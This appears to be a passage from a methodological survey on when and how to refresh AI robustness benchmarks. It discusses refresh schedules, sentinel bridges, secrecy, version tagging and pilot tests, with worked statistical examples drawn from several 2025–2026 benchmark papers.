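Some benchmarks have a good reason to update without waiting for a swap. *RAID* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, says it needs frequent updates because new image generators keep appearing, and it plans to add them in periodic releases. Detectors have to recognise images from these new generators, so an old set of images no longer represents the task. A benchmark that adds distracting sentences to fixed questions doesn't have this reason to change, unless it is meant to represent people who use the newest models to write those sentences.

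## Deciding when to refresh and keeping results comparable

A benchmark maker can refresh on fixed dates or wait until a test shows that the results have changed. Fixed dates are hard to put off, and they limit how long leaked items stay in use. But a scheduled refresh may come too late, or replace perturbations that still work well. Waiting for a test avoids needless replacements, but someone has to decide beforehand which result would justify a refresh, and then run the test.

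### Refreshing on fixed dates

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) has 80 programming problems, which models must solve in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript but no more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. The researchers committed to refreshing the benchmark every six months after its public release, starting on 1 November 2026. Each refresh adds at least 40 private problems, which people write after the refresh date so that no existing model can have trained on them. The researchers then rerun every reported model on the public and private problems together, and add the dated results to the leaderboard while keeping the old ones.

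It is unclear whether the first refresh took place. A search in early December 2026 found no announcement of it, but the refresh may have been late or unpublicised.

The schedule protects against leaks, but combining the public and private scores can hide one. Suppose a model solves 40 of the 80 public problems, partly from memory, and 8 of the 40 private ones. Its combined score is 40%, but it scores 50% on the public problems and 20% on the private ones.

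Results can also change well before the next refresh date. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026) tested agents that could run and revise their programs, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the originals. The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the code in the obscure language. Forbidding this lowered performance in two of the languages by tens of percentage points, so the agents must have been scoring far above the original range. A refresh might not have changed much, since the same technique could work on new problems of the same kind. The benchmark still separated the agents well, so higher scores alone didn't make a refresh necessary.

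Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that security benchmarks should work like a consumer price index, in which statisticians update the basket of goods as people's purchases change. A security benchmark would contain a representative basket of tasks, and its makers would update it as companies patch old software flaws and researchers find new ones. New tasks could come from regular competitions or public vulnerability databases. As a warning, they point to intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s that researchers used for over a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years.

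The comparison suits perturbations that represent real attempts to mislead a model. It works less well for finding the worst case, since a representative basket contains mostly ordinary attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider having models generate the tasks, but warn that this could become circular if the generator and the target share biases. They recommend using a variety of models, training data and settings, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

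A price index stays comparable over time because statisticians price the old and new baskets in the same period and link the two series. Linking test scores this way assumes that the new items are harder by the same amount for every target, which may not be true. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of keeping one set of tasks stable for long-term comparison and continually changing a second set.

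### Deciding which conclusions need a new test

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model named in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the studies, at least one tested model family already had a newer public version, but only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Iacono selected the studies by hand and coded them alone, so these figures can't be generalised to the whole field.

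The audit distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", which is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. Scores, rankings and statements about what AI can't do may need revision after a single major release. A pattern of errors may persist even when the score changes, and findings about people, such as how far students trust a model, often last longer. A claim limited to one version and date, such as "This version scored 68% in September 2024", stays true even if the general claim "language models score 68%" no longer does. Despite its title, the audit doesn't estimate how fast evidence decays.

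For conclusions that are both important and likely to change, Iacono recommends a "sentinel bridge", which is a test of a newer model on a small part of the original material. It has four requirements:

- Researchers choose the cases in advance and explain the choice.
- The cases cover the parts of the task most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult items, borderline cases and important failures.
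- The number of cases depends on the task and the stakes, with no standard percentage.
- Researchers publish the result as a dated addition, whether or not it supports the original conclusion, and leave the original analysis intact.

The bridge can be run after a major new release, when the tested model is withdrawn or its tools change, or on a date set beforehand. Nobody has yet shown that a small bridge predicts the result of a full rerun, and Iacono lists this as a question for future work.

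The bridge tests new targets on old items, but researchers can use the same idea to test a new generator. Choosing only difficult items can then give a badly wrong estimate of the overall change. Suppose the old perturbations fool a target on 300 of 1,000 questions, and the new ones also fool it on 300, of which 180 are the same. A bridge made only from the 300 original failures would show the failure rate falling from 100% to 60%, even though the new perturbations are just as hard overall, because it would leave out the 120 new failures among the other 700 questions. A random sample of all the questions avoids this error. Difficult items are still useful for checking whether particular failures recur, but researchers should report those results separately.

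### Secrecy and longevity

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring system called BenchRisk to assess how well benchmarks are protected against becoming unreliable over time. BenchRisk covers 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures against them. Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either.

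For example, developers may run the benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access lowers its likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference of 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points for all failures and rescales the total to a score between 0 and 100.

Longevity scores were low for most of the 26 benchmarks. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that keeps its evaluator private, scored 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles used in competitions, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the aims of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can replicate the results.

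These scores reflect expert judgments about a benchmark's practices, and there is little evidence that they predict how long it stays useful. Model scores rose more slowly on the private ARC-AGI set than on the other benchmarks, but the comparison covered only seven benchmarks, which McGregor and colleagues call far too few for a conclusion. At least one member of McGregor's group also helped create AILuminate, the top-scoring benchmark.

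Keeping the perturbations secret can slow leaks, but models can still improve and a new generator can still find different weaknesses. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from running a generator swap on the same items. A benchmark maker could instead publish most of the perturbations and keep several sets from the same generator private. Those private sets would provide the noise baseline described earlier, and would later help show whether a target had trained on the published set. Generating them at launch is best, because the company that owns the generator may withdraw it.

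### Updating items with several models' feedback

A refresh that selects items for difficulty needs models to test them on, and the choice of models affects the result. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback from one model with feedback from three. Its system updates whole questions and can change their answers, so the new items aren't perturbations in the sense used here.

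GPT-4o first describes the skill that a question tests. It then writes five new versions of the question, checks their answers and discards invalid versions. The system draws one or three models from a pool of six, measures how poorly they perform on each version and keeps the versions on which they do worst. GPT-4o uses these as examples in the next round, for three rounds in total. The system draws each model about equally often over the whole benchmark.

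The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems before and after the update. "Tuned" means trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Original | Feedback from one model | Feedback from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 90.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 78.3 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 41.3 | 26.4 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 52.2 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
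| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 |
| Average | 71.2 | 46.8 | 37.9 |

With feedback from three models, average accuracy fell by 33 points instead of 24. Using three models also made the new items harder for a set of commonsense questions and a set of harmful requests. Invalid items explain little of the fall on GSM8K, since human experts judged 96 of 100 updated problems correct.

Part of the advantage of using three models may come from the choice of targets, because the same six models provided the feedback and were evaluated in the final test. Each target helped select about a sixth of the items it was later tested on when one model was used per item, and about half when three were used. Testing a model from outside the pool would show whether the items are harder in general.

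The paper's measure of fairness adds no information to its measure of separability, another of its goals. Fairness is 100 minus the mean distance of each model's failure rate from the average, and separability is the mean distance of each model's accuracy from the average. These distances are the same, so fairness always equals 100 minus separability. A test that every model failed completely would score 100 for fairness. On GSM8K, the update with three models raised fairness from 84.8 to 87.8 and therefore lowered separability from 15.2 to 12.2.

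A higher fairness score also doesn't mean that the update affected every model equally. Mistral lost 12.8 points while the untuned Llama-3.2-3B lost 47.7, so Mistral went from trailing that model by 21.9 points to leading it by 13.0. The original ranking might have reflected memorised problems, or the new items might target weaknesses that the Llama models share. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

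Selecting items against current models also gives newer ones an advantage, as on *AutoSciBench*. If a refresh needs selection, the feedback should come from models that won't appear in the ranking.

### Keeping versions separate

Even small changes to a benchmark can make old and new scores incomparable. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) scored GPT-4 on the original and corrected versions of an office-task benchmark. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, although the corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks. Anyone comparing a 2026 model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's published 49% would overstate the progress by about eight points.

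Rankings usually change less than scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between 19 agents' results before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A typical agent moved about one and a half places and none moved more than three, but individual scores changed by as much as 12 points. Of the 28 defects found, 12 had appeared after release, for example because outside software had changed, so a benchmark can need repairs even if nobody edits its items.

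Changes to scoring, like changes to items, can make results incomparable. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied the updated scoring rules of τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, to 800 stored airline conversations, and 77 verdicts changed. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. The release notes listed the corrections but included no warning that scores were no longer comparable.

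*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, uses fixed releases to keep scores comparable. Each release has a permanent tag, and corrections go into a new release with its own tag and list of contents, leaving the old one unchanged. Researchers should compare scores only within the same official release. All the paper's results come from the release of 24 June 2026. The original OSWorld lacked this protection, and the research organisation Epoch AI warns that continual changes to the benchmark's instructions make comparisons over time uncertain.

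Fixed releases keep results comparable only if people compare scores from the same release. The website Steel.dev lists scores from the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 in one table, along with scores from a subset of tasks that runs offline. GPT-5.6 Sol has one row with 62.6% and another with 65.7% on the offline subset. The top score, 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, comes from a run with modified tasks and grading. The site explains these differences in notes, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will compare results from different tests.

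A benchmark's release history can show which scores are comparable. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, lists every release and what changed in it. A score is comparable with others from the same version, or from a later version that only added models. *OS-Omni* (2026) plans separate releases of 300 computer tasks each and reports each score with its release number. Each release is designed to be harder than the last, so scores from different releases can't show progress on their own.

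Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, recommend testing each new model first on a fixed set of questions, to measure change on the same material, and then on a newly added set, with its results reported separately. Replacing old questions would change both the test's time period and its difficulty. They also advise keeping every question, passage, prompt, model setting, response and judgment from each release.

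Their experiment shows that a combined result can mislead. Models answered questions about news events after reading a passage that supported a false answer. One prompt let the model weigh the passage against its own knowledge, while another told it to check the passage but answer from it. The second prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers by 32.1 points for events before its training data ended, and lowered it by 0.7 points for later events. Combining the 3,629 questions would give a rise of about 16 points, which is wrong for both periods.

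Even a fixed set can start to measure something different. Later models will have trained on data about the newer events, so the false passages will contradict facts they know. A higher score on those questions could then reflect more knowledge rather than better handling of misleading passages the model can't check.

### Testing both targets on both sets

When a benchmark gets new perturbations and new targets at the same time, researchers should test an old and a new target on both sets. In this invented example, two generators perturbed the same source questions:

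| | Old set | New set | Cost of the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old target | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| New target | 75 | 62 | 13 |
| Improvement | 15 | 7 | |

The new target is 15 points better than the old target on the old set but only 7 points better on the new set. The improvement shrinks by 8 points because the new target does 13 points worse on the new set than on the old set, while the old target does only 5 points worse.

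The new target is clearly better than the old one on either set. But if the benchmark maker published only the old target's score on the old set and the new target's score on the new set, readers would see a rise from 60 to 62 and might conclude that models had hardly improved. Linking the sets as in a price index would also understate the improvement. The old target scored 5 points lower on the new set, so linking would add 5 to the new target's 62 and estimate its score on the old set as 67, when it actually scored 75.

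The new target may have lost more because it trained on the published old set or because the new generator exploits a weakness that the old one missed. A private set that the old generator wrote at launch helps separate these explanations. If the new target scores about 75 on that set too, memory of the published perturbations probably isn't the cause. If it scores about 62 while the old target still scores 60, its result on the published set was probably inflated. Broken items could also be the cause, since they can penalise the more knowledgeable target.

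Scoring both targets on the original, unperturbed questions also shows how much the perturbations lower each score. Suppose the old target scores 70 on the original questions and the new one scores 85. Both drop by 10 points on the old perturbed set, so the new target's 15-point lead there comes entirely from answering more of the original questions correctly. On the new set, the new target drops by 23 points and the old one by 15, so the new target still scores higher but is less robust to the new perturbations.

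The 8-point difference is also less certain than any single score. Suppose switching sets changes the result on 14% of questions for the old target and 20% for the new one, and these changes are independent. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 15.8 points. With 1,000 questions, it narrows to about 4.5 to 11.5 points.

This comparison requires access to the old target. *FutureBench* has no results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its older questions, because the model was unavailable when Lai and Huang ran that part. Including a few open-weight models in every release helps, since researchers can store copies and retest them years later.

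### A procedure for deciding

The procedure below combines the evidence and recommendations above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It schedules an inexpensive test at regular intervals and allows a full refresh only after evidence of a change.

1. **State the purpose.** Write down the benchmark's main conclusions and whether its perturbations represent ordinary variation or attempts to mislead. For ordinary variation, a stronger generator alone isn't a reason to refresh.
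2. **Fix the triggers.** Before seeing any new results, set an equivalence margin for each level conclusion, name the pairs of targets whose order matters and define how many new failures would overturn a claim of robustness.
3. **Schedule the pilot.** Run a pilot swap on a set date, perhaps once or twice a year, and sooner if a new generator clearly misleads a separate group of targets more often than the old one does.
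4. **Run it on a random sample.** Have the new generator rewrite a few hundred items with the old prompt, and again with a looser prompt that gives it room to use its ability. Include the newest targets, several old ones and a private set from the old generator.
5. **Check validity.** Have reviewers examine a random sample from each set without knowing which generator wrote it. If the new set contains more broken items, improve the filter and repeat the pilot.
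6. **Compare the results with the triggers.** Refresh if one is met and a second random sample confirms it. If the result is inconclusive, enlarge the sample.
7. **Publish a separate release.** Keep the old set available, and test the same old and new targets on both sets.

The rules differ by type of conclusion:

| Conclusion | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Level: these attacks cost models about 12 points | The drop changes by more than the margin, and noise can't explain it | Refresh, and report the new drop alongside the old one |
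| Ranking: A is more robust than B | The lead disappears or reverses by more than the noise between sets | Refresh, and retest every ranked target on the new set |
| Robustness: A resists this kind of attack | The new perturbations cause enough valid failures, and those failures recur | Withdraw or narrow the claim immediately, even before a refresh |

A claim of robustness needs a faster response because a pilot can disprove it without measuring how common the failures are. A full refresh is necessary only if the benchmark is also meant to estimate how common they are. A pilot is also more worthwhile if the best targets tie near the maximum score on the old set. If the new perturbations separate their scores, a refresh is worthwhile.

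The validity check can reverse the decision. Suppose the trigger is a 5-point change, and scores fall by 8 points in the pilot. Reviewers find that 9% of the new items are broken, compared with 2% of the old ones. If the target would have answered 70% of the extra broken items correctly, they account for about 5 of the 8 points. The remaining 3 points fall short of the trigger, so the benchmark maker should repair the filter and run the pilot again.

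A small pilot is better at detecting a large change than at showing that nothing important has changed. If the result changes on 14% of 400 questions, the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 5.2 points in one target's score. If the true shift is zero, it has an 80% chance of confirming that the shift is within about ±5.5 points, but a lower chance of confirming any narrower margin. An 80% chance of confirming a margin of ±3 points would require about 1,330 questions, as calculated earlier.

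Repeated tests also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each comparison has a 5% chance of meeting its trigger by accident, ten independent comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is the same whether one pilot compares ten pairs of targets or ten pilots make one comparison each. Requiring a second independent sample to meet the same trigger lowers the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25% for a single comparison, and from about 40% to about 2.5% for ten.
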